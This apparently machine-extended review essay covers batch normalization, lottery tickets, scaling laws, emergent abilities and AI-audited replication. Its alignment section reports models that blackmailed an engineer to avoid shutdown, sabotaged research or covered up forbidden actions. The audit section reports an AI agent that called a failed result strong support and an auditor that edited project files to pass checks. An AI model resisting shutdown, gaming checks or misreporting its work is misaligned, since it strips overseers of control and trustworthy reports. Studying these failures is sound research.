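Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a step that rescales each neuron's total before it passes through the nonlinear function. If $x$ is the total for one training example, and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of that total over the current batch, the step computes

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta.$$

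The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and the network learns $\gamma$ and $\beta$ along with its weights. Suppose a neuron's totals for a batch of four images are 2, 4, 6 and 8. The mean and variance are both 5, so the normalized values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If an update to the earlier layers triples every total and adds 10, the normalized values stay the same.

With batch normalization, a leading image classifier reached its original accuracy in one fourteenth as many training steps, and engineers could use much higher learning rates. Ioffe and Szegedy attributed this to a reduction in what they called internal covariate shift, the change in each layer's inputs as the layers before it learn. They argued that this shift slows learning because each layer has to keep readjusting. With functions such as tanh, it can also push neurons into the range where the function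 is nearly flat and the gradient vanishes. Normalization holds the mean and variance of the inputs steadier, although some drift remains because $\gamma$ and $\beta$ also change during training.

### Putting the shift back

By 2018 most deep networks used batch normalization. Most people accepted that it worked by reducing shifts in the distribution of each layer's inputs during training, but there was little direct evidence for this. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* by training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and adding random noise to the activations after each batch normalization layer. The noise had a nonzero mean, and its distribution changed at every training step, so each layer's inputs kept shifting.

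The noisy network trained almost as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization and much better than the one without normalization, even though its activations were less stable than either's. The network without normalization could not train at all when the group added the same noise to it, so a shift can do harm. But stable inputs can't be the reason normalized networks train faster, because the noisy network trained well without them.

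Santurkar and colleagues also tried a definition of the shift more closely tied to learning. For each layer, they compared the gradient before and after an update to all the earlier layers. If normalization reduces a layer's need to readjust to such updates, the two gradients should be more similar with normalization than without it. Instead, they were about as similar or less so. In a 25-layer linear network without normalization, the gradients barely changed. When normalization was added, the gradients before and after the update were almost uncorrelated, yet the network learned far better.

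### The smoothness explanation

Santurkar's group proposed that batch normalization makes the loss smoother. Gradient descent works best if the slope is still similar at the end of each step. If the slope starts at 1, ending at 0.9 means a larger step would have been safe, while ending at −5 means the step went too far. In their image classifier, the gradient changed far less along a step with normalization, and early in training the difference was close to a factor of 100.

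They also proved that, at the same weights, the slope of the loss with respect to a layer's outputs is at most $\gamma/\sigma$ times as large with normalization as without it. It is usually smaller than that. With the four totals above and $\gamma = 1$, normalization reduces the slope by at least 55%. If the totals' standard deviation is less than $\gamma$, the factor is above 1 and the guarantee is weaker. The theorem also compares the two networks only at the same weights, and training soon gives them different ones.

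In an appendix to *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen and colleagues measured smoothness along the path that training takes. With full-batch gradient descent, they found no evidence that batch normalization improved smoothness, and they argued that some of Santurkar's plots agreed with this finding. The result is expected if sharpness rises until it reaches a limit set by the learning rate, because two networks trained at the same learning rate would then end up about equally sharp.

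Smoothness may still matter early in training. In 2021 Justin Gilmer and colleagues found that training becomes unstable when a network enters regions too sharply curved for its learning rate. They also found that warm-up, which starts with a low learning rate and gradually raises it, could improve stability as much as batch normalization did. This supports a narrower version of Santurkar's idea, that normalization helps a network get through the early steps at a high learning rate.

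Another possible explanation is that batch normalization separates the direction of a neuron's weights from their length. If the weights all double, the neuron's totals double too, and normalization cancels the change. Only the direction of the weights then affects the output, while $\gamma$ sets the scale. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018), by Jonas Kohler and colleagues, attributes the faster training to this separation and proves a speed-up in some simple settings. A related method that normalizes the weights instead of the activations speeds up training in a similar way.

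Balestriero and Baraniuk (2022), in *Batch Normalization Explained*, emphasize where neurons switch on and off. A ReLU neuron whose weighted inputs total 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four images is on for all of them, so it acts as a linear function on those images. After normalization, with $\beta = 0$, it is on for two and off for two. They show that normalization moves the boundaries between on and off toward the data even when the weights are random, which gives training a better starting point. They also argue that the small random differences between batches improve generalization.

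These accounts could all be partly right. *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* (2025) presents the covariate-shift explanation as the original motivation and cites the noise experiment against it. The verdict on batch normalization is "mechanism replaced", though researchers have not agreed on a new explanation. Most language models now use a variant that normalizes each token's activations separately, so explanations that depend on batches don't apply to them.

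### How to find a winning ticket

Engineers have long known that they can delete most of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy. This is called pruning. But when they trained the small network that remained from new random weights, it usually did worse. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin, in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), proposed that the small network needs the starting weights it had inside the large one. Their procedure was:

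1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete a fixed share of the weights, such as 20%, choosing those closest to zero.
4. Reset the remaining weights to their saved starting values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is as small as desired, then train it one last time.

After ten rounds of pruning 20% of the remaining weights, about 11% are left, since $0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Frankle and Carbin found networks 10–20% of the original's size or smaller that matched its test accuracy in no more training steps. They called these networks winning tickets. Some learned faster than the original and reached higher accuracy. As a control, they kept the same connections but drew new random starting weights. The networks then learned more slowly and were less accurate, so the connections alone did not account for the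 result.

Frankle and Carbin also conjectured more broadly that large networks are easier to train because they contain more possible winning tickets, and that SGD finds and trains a well-initialized subnetwork.

### Larger networks and a later starting point

Even in the original paper, the procedure found no winning tickets for two deeper networks on CIFAR-10 at the usual high learning rate. It found them only with a lower rate or with warm-up.

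In 2018 Zhuang Liu and colleagues studied networks from which whole channels (groups of neurons that apply the same filter across an image) had been pruned. These smaller networks did just as well when trained from new random weights, so the benefit of pruning came from the architecture it found. In the group's tests, Frankle and Carbin's starting weights beat random ones at a low learning rate but had no advantage at a higher rate, which gave better accuracy overall. In 2019 Trevor Gale and colleagues tried both groups' experiments on ImageNet and on a translation task. They found that networks with individual weights pruned were less accurate when trained from scratch, with either set of starting weights, than networks produced by standard pruning.

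Frankle, Carbin and two colleagues repaired the claim the same year by changing step 4. They rewound the weights to their values from between 0.1% and 7% of the way through training, instead of resetting them to their values before training. They could then remove 80% of the weights from ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, without losing accuracy.

A follow-up experiment suggested why the delay helps. The group trained two copies of a network from the same point but showed them the examples in different random orders. They then measured the error along a straight line between the two copies' final weights. If the error stays low along the line, both copies have ended up in the same low-error region. The pruned networks reached full accuracy only if they passed this test. Small MNIST networks passed when the copies were split at initialization, while ImageNet networks passed only when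 they were split after a little training. Apparently, a large network's random starting weights don't fully determine which region it ends up in, which also depends on the order of the examples in the first few passes.

Pretraining can take the place of rewinding. In 2020 Tianlong Chen and colleagues found winning tickets in BERT with 40% to 90% of the weights removed, depending on the task. They didn't need to rewind to a point during fine-tuning, since BERT's starting weights already came from long training.

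The claim that winning tickets exist at random initialization has been narrowed to small networks and gentle training settings. The revised claim, that they exist in the weights from early in training, has held up better, but its practical value is less clear. Alex Renda, Frankle and Carbin reported in 2020 that keeping the final weights after pruning and repeating the original learning-rate schedule works at least as well as returning to the early weights. Finding a ticket also takes many full training runs. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists efficiency, scale and the lack of an agreed experimental setting as open problems. The lack of an agreed setting is serious because conclusions about the hypothesis have changed with the learning rate.

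The conjecture about why large networks train well has not been confirmed. Theorists have proved that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that performs well without training, but this doesn't mean that SGD works by finding one.

### Training without gradient noise

The order of examples matters because each batch gives SGD a slightly different gradient. Keskar's account of sharp minima used this noise to explain why small batches generalize better. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Jonas Geiping and colleagues removed the noise by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent.

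| Training images | Method | Steps | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set | SGD, standard settings | 117,000 | 84.3% |
| Original set | SGD, tuned settings | 117,000 | 90.1% |
| Original set | Full batch, with clipping and a penalty | 3,000 | 89.2% |
| Fixed set, ten times larger | SGD | 117,000 | 95.2% |
| Fixed set, ten times larger | Full batch, longer training only | 3,000 | 88.4% |
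| Fixed set, ten times larger | Full batch, with clipping and a penalty | 3,000 | 95.1% |

The larger set contained altered copies of the images. The group made these copies once and kept them fixed, so the copies added no randomness during training. Full-batch training matched SGD almost exactly on this set and came within a point of carefully tuned SGD on the original images. Gradient noise is therefore not necessary for good generalization, at least on this task.

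But full-batch training needed help. Clipping limits the length of any step, which keeps training stable. The penalty has a closer connection to SGD. Samuel Smith and colleagues had calculated in 2021 that, with small steps, SGD behaves on average like full-batch gradient descent on a slightly different loss,

$$F(\theta) + \frac{\eta}{4m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\|\nabla F_k(\theta)\|^2,$$

where $F_k$ is the loss on batch $k$ and $m$ is the number of batches. Suppose there are two batches, with slopes of 1 and −1 at some point. The slopes cancel, so plain full-batch gradient descent would stop there, but the average squared slope is 1. At another point, both slopes may be zero, and so is the extra term. SGD therefore tends to prefer places where the batches agree. Geiping's group penalized a similar quantity, so they removed the randomness of small batches while adding back much of their average effect.

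The experiment shows that generalization doesn't require random noise, but it doesn't rule out the weaker claim that small batches favour better solutions. The weaker claim may not matter much for language models, which are usually trained on each passage only once or a few times. In 2023 Nikhil Vyas and colleagues studied training on images and text in which every example is new. Small batches reduced the computation per step but didn't lead to better solutions, and the noisy runs seemed to follow roughly the path that noiseless training would take.

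Two other results support the same conclusion. Frederik Kunstner and colleagues found in 2023 that the optimizer Adam beats plain gradient descent on transformers even with full batches, so noise is not the main reason for Adam's advantage. In 2025 Martin Marek and colleagues showed that language models can train stably on batches of a single example if the optimizer's settings are adjusted, and do at least as well as with larger batches for the same compute. Small batches are a sensible choice for language models mainly because they are efficient.

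### Teaching a model why

Researchers are now running similar experiments on alignment training, which teaches a language model to behave as its developers intend. Training can't cover every situation, so the intended behavior has to carry over to new ones, and often it doesn't. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, cite studies in which models lost their safety training after fine-tuning on harmless data, or gave harmful answers when the question was in the past tense or in a language with little training data.

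In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure in which Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The group trained Claude Sonnet 4 further on different data and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over dilemmas about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

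| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in similar dilemmas | about 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The most informative comparison is between the second and third rows. The model behaves well in every training example in both, so the large difference must come from something other than the action. Kutasov and colleagues attribute it to the reasons given in the answers. Training on the advice data worked as well as training on the largest set and used one twenty-eighth of the tokens, even though in those conversations the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. It also improved behaviour on a broader automated audit,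 while training on similar dilemmas did not.

It is less certain that the reasons caused the improvement. The group's most important step in producing the advice data was to have Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%. But rewriting an answer can change its tone, detail and conclusions as well as its reasoning.

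Kutasov and colleagues think the original failure occurred because Claude 4's safety data consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so when the model had to act on its own with tools, it relied on what it had learned about AIs from its original training text, including science fiction. In one test, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the dilemma had a different name. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In smaller models, the benefit persisted after further training with reinforcement learning.

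Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested more cleanly whether earlier documents shape what a model learns from later examples. They trained two copies of a model on different documents, then gave both the same fine-tuning. The fine-tuning taught both copies the same preferences about cheese, as The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes. One copy had been trained on documents that explained those preferences by pro-American values, and the other on documents that explained them by affordability. After fine-tuning, the first leaned toward pro-American policy positions, while the second preferred accessible products in areas such as art and fashion. Since the fine-tuning was identical, the documents must have caused the difference.

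The method also reduced harmful actions in shutdown scenarios, from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B. Li and colleagues had not tested whether the reduction would persist through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and two of his co-authors also advised or worked on this study, so it is not an independent replication.

### Do Anthropic's two statements conflict?

Seven months after Kutasov's results, Lindsey (2026) wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He added that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

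The two statements are compatible, because Lindsey's "often" describes the usual outcome of many attempts, while the May study reports the best methods from a long search. Kutasov's group also found poor generalization when they trained on cases that resembled the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not. The group found that some other kinds of training generalized much better, which Lindsey doesn't deny.

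Lindsey's statement is evidence that the new methods had not largely solved the problem. Anthropic has used them in every production model since Opus 4.5, yet Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have since attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that their tests covered only a few kinds of misbehaviour, and that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating.

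The evidence that alignment training generalizes is therefore limited to certain kinds of training and the situations tested so far. Researchers can't yet predict which kinds will work. Biderman and colleagues argue that a science of training should be able to predict a model's properties before the training run, as researchers already do for its loss. Kutasov's group found its best data by trying many variants, and still doesn't fully understand why documents about the constitution work better than conversations with the same content.

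## Regularities across many models: scaling laws and sudden abilities

The loss forecasts that Biderman and colleagues mention come from scaling laws. Researchers train a series of small models, fit a curve to their losses and use it to predict the loss of a larger model before training it. They don't need to know what the models compute, so a curve can predict accurately even when nobody knows why. It can also predict badly because of a detail of how they trained the small models.

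### How to spend 100 times more compute

A language model's loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured this loss for transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. With plenty of training text, it followed a power law in the number of parameters $N$:

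$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076},$$

where $N_c$ is a constant. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5%, and multiplying them by ten lowers it by 16%. The loss followed similar laws in the amount of text and of compute, and some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

Training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so with fixed compute, a larger model has to learn from less text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, which means the amount of text grows as compute to the power 0.27. A developer with 100 times more compute should therefore use $100^{0.73} \approx 29$ times as many parameters but only 3.5 times as much text. Over the next two years, developers mostly made models bigger. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280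 billion, but both learned from 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the exponent relating the best model size to compute in three ways, and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. With an exponent of 0.5, the best use of 100 times more compute is to train a model with 10 times as many parameters on 10 times as much text. To test this, they used about the same compute as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and it also did better on most other tasks. This was only one comparison, but they had predicted the outcome from much smaller models.

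### Where the gap came from

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed Kaplan's learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, and Kaplan's group had used the same long schedule for every run. Short runs therefore ended while the rate was still high, which made training on less text look worse than it was.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by reproducing Kaplan's setup and correcting one thing at a time.

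| Setup | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Counting the last layer's computation | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up for smaller models | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Batch size and optimizer tuned for each model size, no decay | 0.50 |

(The first figure is above 0.73 because Kaplan's published exponent includes a correction for batch size. Without it, theirs was 0.88.)

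The last layer, which computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, accounts for much of the computation in a small model but little in a large one. Leaving it out understated the computation by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Warm-up, the period when the learning rate rises, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens. Many small models should have finished training before then, so they needed extra text to get past it. Both problems distorted the small end of the curve and made the best model size seem to grow too fast. The batches were also so large that small models took only a few hundred steps.

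Matching the learning-rate decay to each run lowered the exponent only from 0.60 to 0.57, and the final setup reached 0.50 without any decay. Hoffmann's rule was right, but the paper's explanation for why Kaplan's rule differed belongs in the category "mechanism replaced".

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. Kaplan's group had left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. For models shaped like Hoffmann's, the total is roughly

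$$N + 47{,}491\,N^{1/3},$$

where $N$ excludes embeddings. At 10 million parameters the second term doubles the total, while at 10 billion it adds only 1%. Pearce and Song took Hoffmann's formula for the loss, simulated models of Kaplan's sizes and counted parameters Kaplan's way. The exponent came out between 0.74 and 0.78. They also trained five tiny models, and the same runs gave 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

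The two groups agree that counting was the largest single cause, but they disagree about how much of the gap it explains. In Porian's experiments, it explains less than half.

### An error in one of Hoffmann's fits

Hoffmann's third estimate came from fitting a formula to the final losses:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta}.$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other terms are the loss added by limited parameters and limited text. The best model size for a given amount of compute is proportional to that amount raised to the power $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, which is 0.5 if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal.

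Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of Hoffmann's graphs, and found that the published formula fitted them badly. The formula also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. Hoffmann's group had reported that the exponent was between 0.454 and 0.455, a range so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

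Hoffmann's group had made two mistakes. They averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped too early. They also rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the last term by 13% for a typical dataset. Correcting both gave an exponent of 0.51 and a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which brought Hoffmann's three estimates into closer agreement.

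Later checks also support an exponent near 0.5 for this data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) altered the models' recorded sizes in several ways, and the main results held under sizable changes. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the same runs with a neural network, without assuming Hoffmann's formula. This gave a better fit, with exponents of 0.48 for parameters and 0.50 for text.

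### The rule in use

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers still use Hoffmann's methods, most often the second. In that method, they train models of different sizes on the same compute budget, fit a parabola to the losses and take the size at its lowest point as the best. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, the true curve is lopsided, so the parabola's lowest point is slightly off. In real experiments, the error grows when the tested sizes are not centred on the best one.

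Czech and colleagues applied the method to Meta's published small runs for Llama 3 and extrapolated to the budget of the largest Llama 3 model. Its estimate of the best amount of training text was about 60% too high, but following it would have wasted only 6.5% of the compute, or about $1.4 million. The loss changes slowly near the best model size, so a developer can get the ratio of text to model size quite wrong and still waste little compute.

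The exponent also depends on the data. Czech and colleagues collected published values, some of which are below.

| Training data | Exponent for model size | Parameters for 100 times more compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's early web text | 0.450 | 8 times |
| DeepSeek's later web text | 0.524 | 11 times |
| OpenWebText2, measured by DeepSeek | 0.578 | 14 times |
| Visual data in a multimodal model | 0.37 | 5.5 times |
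| Protein sequences with parts hidden | 0.776 | 36 times |

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, suggested that cleaner training text favours larger models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 20 tokens per parameter as an empirical calibration, because the number doesn't follow cleanly from the fitted formula.

Developers often deliberately train small and medium models on far more text than the rule recommends, because a smaller model costs less each time someone uses it. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Czech and colleagues note that developers still often train the largest models close to the rule's optimum.

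Such lopsided runs exposed a weakness in Hoffmann's formula, in which extra text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in *Skaling* that the formula's errors are small for balanced models and grow when there is far too much or far too little text for the parameters. They therefore added the loss from having too few parameters to the loss from having too little text, and raised the sum to a power $k$ before adding $E$. If $k$ is 1, this is Hoffmann's formula, but for any other value the benefit of extra text depends on the size of the model. Kaplan's original formula had a similar outer power, which Hoffmann's group dropped. Restoring it cut the average error on much larger models from 5.2% to 0.7% in one set of runs, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% in another. At the scale of the largest current models, the optimal ratios of text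 to parameters calculated from the old and new formulas can differ a hundredfold. In the comparisons Videau and colleagues could make, the new formula was closer to the measured optimum.

### Accurate losses, uncertain compute

Forecasts of the loss itself have been accurate. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a power law fitted to Hoffmann's models of up to 4 billion parameters predicted the losses of his larger models with an average error of 1.3%. Fitting a slightly curved surface instead reduced the error to 0.8%, which is consistent with a bend that Hoffmann's group had noticed at high compute budgets. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a law for models of particle physics data that predicted the losses of five new models to within 1%, including models trained with up to 113 times the largest compute used for fitting.

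Good forecasts can require more than the standard formula. *Meta Models* (2026) compares methods for forecasting loss on Delphi, an open series of language models. The test runs used up to 333 times the compute of the largest run in the fit. Hoffmann's formula missed the loss by 0.149 on average. The Delphi team's forecast missed by 0.018, and a machine-learning method that corrected the formula's errors missed by 0.009.

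A forecast can be within 1% of the true loss and still be far off about how much compute a target loss requires. With Besiroglu's corrected constants, the best possible model trained with $10^{25}$ operations has a loss of about 1.91, of which no model can remove 1.82. Lowering the total loss by 1% would take about 3.5 times as much compute.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured this uncertainty on four published series of models. They searched for every curve that fitted the small models at least as well as the standard method's curve. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data, the predictions of the compute needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of this spread arises because the standard method often misses the best fit. But in an artificial example, two curves both within 1% of the best possible fit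 still disagreed by a factor of 75.

The survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) covers more than 50 papers on scaling laws and finds that many omit details needed to reproduce the work. Choices about training and fitting can change the conclusions, so an exponent from a single study is less reliable than the trend it describes.

### Why power laws?

Several theories can produce a power law. In 2020 Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed that a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and learns an answer for each. In a space with $d$ dimensions, halving the width of the regions multiplies their number by $2^d$, so the loss falls more slowly when the data has more dimensions.

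Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that models learn many separate skills, starting with the ones they use most often. If predicting text requires the $k$-th skill with a frequency proportional to $1/k^2$, the total frequency of all skills beyond the $n$-th is about proportional to $1/n$. If the number of skills a model learns is also proportional to its size $N$, the avoidable part of its loss falls as $1/N$. Frequencies that fall more slowly with $k$ give exponents closer to the measured ones.

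*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) looks for the cause of scaling laws in the statistics of language. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) also do this in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, using a toy model that predicts each word from the one before it. In the toy model, a scaling law arises solely because a few words are very common and most are rare. Its predictions closely matched experiments on real text, but Enoch and Dohmatob write that explanations from first principles are still limited even in simple settings.

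The explanation of scaling laws is contested. Each of these theories was built to produce a straight line on a logarithmic graph, so observing one doesn't show which theory is right. The smooth trends have held, though better formulas have replaced the first ones. The exponents have a mixed record. Kaplan's 0.73 has been overturned as a general rule, while Hoffmann's 0.5 is a good approximation for ordinary text but a poor one for some other data.

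### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Performance on a task can jump suddenly as models grow, even when their loss falls smoothly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small models' results would not predict it. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score rose sharply.

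Such a pattern can mislead. In one of their examples, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. OpenAI's researchers suspected the architecture or the training objective, but Google's PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had suggested.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that such jumps come from the metric. They claimed that discontinuous or nonlinear metrics make abilities seem to emerge, while continuous or linear ones show smooth and predictable progress (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025). Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the score is $p^{10}$.

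| Accuracy per token | Exact-match score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

A model that gets half the tokens right would usually still score zero on a test with a few hundred questions.

Wei's group had anticipated part of this argument. They measured the loss on six tasks with apparent jumps and found that it was already improving in models that scored no better than chance. But they thought the metric only partly explained the jumps, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice questions, where partial credit makes no difference.

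Multiple-choice scores also have a threshold. If the most likely wrong option stays at a probability of 0.30 while the right one rises steadily from 0.20 to 0.40, the score for that question goes from 0 to 1 as the right option passes 0.30. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes this as the mechanism behind many apparent jumps. It can fully explain a jump in an average over thousands of questions only if many of them cross their thresholds at about the same time.

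### Jumps that remain under smooth metrics

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, tested the explanation that abilities only look sudden because of the metric, using MMLU and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. They replaced accuracy with the probability of the right answer and with the Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities of all the answers are from the truth. Neither metric has a threshold, but both stayed near chance until the model's loss on its training text fell below a certain point, and then improved.

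Du's group therefore defined emergence by a model's loss instead of its size. This makes the jumps somewhat less mysterious, because researchers can forecast the loss. But to predict a jump, they would also have to know the loss at which it happens, and so far they learn this only after some model has passed it.

Chance also affects whether an ability seems to appear suddenly. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models of the same size from different random seeds and found that on some tasks the runs split into a group that learned the task and a group that didn't. If successful runs score 90% and failed runs 10%, then a larger model size that raises the chance of success from 40% to 60% would raise the average score from 42% to 58%, but the median from 10% to 90%. A developer who trains one model of each size could see either a sudden jump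 or steady progress. Zhao and colleagues found the two groups even when they measured loss instead of accuracy, so the choice of metric did not create the split.

Their experiments included artificial tasks as well as grammar and multiple-choice questions, all with models small enough to train many times. Nobody trains dozens of copies of the largest models, so it is unclear how much of the variation in their results comes from chance.

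The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a re-analysis of thousands of models from a public leaderboard, in which none of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. This counts against the idea that sudden jumps are typical of widely used benchmarks. But models on a leaderboard differ in training data and methods as well as size, which could hide a jump that would be visible within one model family.

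Both sides' claims have been narrowed. Many of the original jumps came from strict scoring, but some remain under continuous metrics. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends that researchers who report a jump also try a continuous metric, different prompts and questions of different difficulty, and look for internal changes that precede the jump, as Nanda and colleagues did for grokking.

Even when the metric explains a jump, researchers may still be unable to forecast it. The formula $p^{10}$ gives the exact-match score once the accuracy per token is known, but a scaling law predicts the average loss over all text, which can fall without any improvement in arithmetic. Wei's group found that they could not use their loss measurements to predict the model size at which an ability would appear.

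## Replication audits and the judgement of laboratories and critics

Researchers have revised their views on emergent abilities, scaling exponents and many other subjects, but a list of revisions doesn't show how often theories of neural networks fail. Measuring that would require testing a sample of claims chosen without regard to how doubtful they looked. The closest studies so far are audits of research papers and their code, which mostly measure how carefully people ran and reported their experiments.

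### An AI auditor and 30 projects

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, February 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reads a research project, runs its code and fills in a checklist. The paper reports the system's results for 30 projects in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain the computations inside trained networks. The projects failed 27.3% of the consistency checks, which compare the plan, code, results and conclusions, and 60% of the execution checks, which assess code quality.

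An AI agent had produced 20 of the 30 projects. In ten of them it tried to repeat known results, such as the indirect object circuit and the algorithm for modular addition, and in the other ten it explored open questions, such as how a model recognizes sarcasm. The remaining ten projects were published work by human researchers, including the code for ROME. Most of the sample is therefore evidence about one AI agent's work, not about the field's published theories.

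The rates that Bai and colleagues published for single checks imply the following counts.

| Consistency check | Projects that failed, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Reports error bars or statistical tests | 24 |
| Carries out every step of its plan | 7 |
| Justifies its main choices and conclusions | 7 |
| Finds an effect of meaningful size | 2 |
| Draws conclusions that match its recorded results | 1 |

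More than half of the failures were for missing error bars or tests, which makes a claim harder to assess but doesn't make it false. All 20 AI-written projects failed this check, as did four of the ten human ones. Only one project failed the last check in the table, the AI agent's attempt to repeat the indirect object study. The circuit it found kept −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, which means it slightly favoured the wrong name on average. The agent still wrote that the result "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Because the study was repeated badly, the result is not evidence against the original circuit.

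The 60% figure is even weaker evidence that theories are false. A project could fail an execution check because its code crashed, computed the wrong thing, repeated earlier code or served no purpose. Human judges agreed with the system about repeated code only 30–40% of the time. Many crashes in AI-written projects happened early, and the agent fixed them later.

The scoring rule also raised both figures. Bai and colleagues ran every check three times and counted a failure if any run failed. If each run independently had a 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound project, the project would fail about 14% of the time under this rule. The three runs usually agreed, so the real inflation is probably smaller.

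A project can fail a check even though its claim is right. In a study of how a model completes acronyms, the AI agent reported a score of 0.66 for its circuit, using only the first 20 examples. MechEvalAgent got 0.72 on the whole dataset. This counted as a failure because the scores differed by more than 5%, although the higher score supported the claim more strongly. Code can also run perfectly when the interpretation is wrong. Anyone can rerun ROME and make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, but Hase and colleagues found that a successful edit doesn't show where the model stored the fact.

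Three members of the team checked the system's work by hand, one per project. They found 87 failures, 67 of which the system had caught. The system also reported 51 that they had missed. Some of the problems would matter to anyone building on the research. For example, one human-written project lacked the code for two of its published experiments. But the system needs supervision, because early versions sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass.

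### Other attempts to reproduce papers

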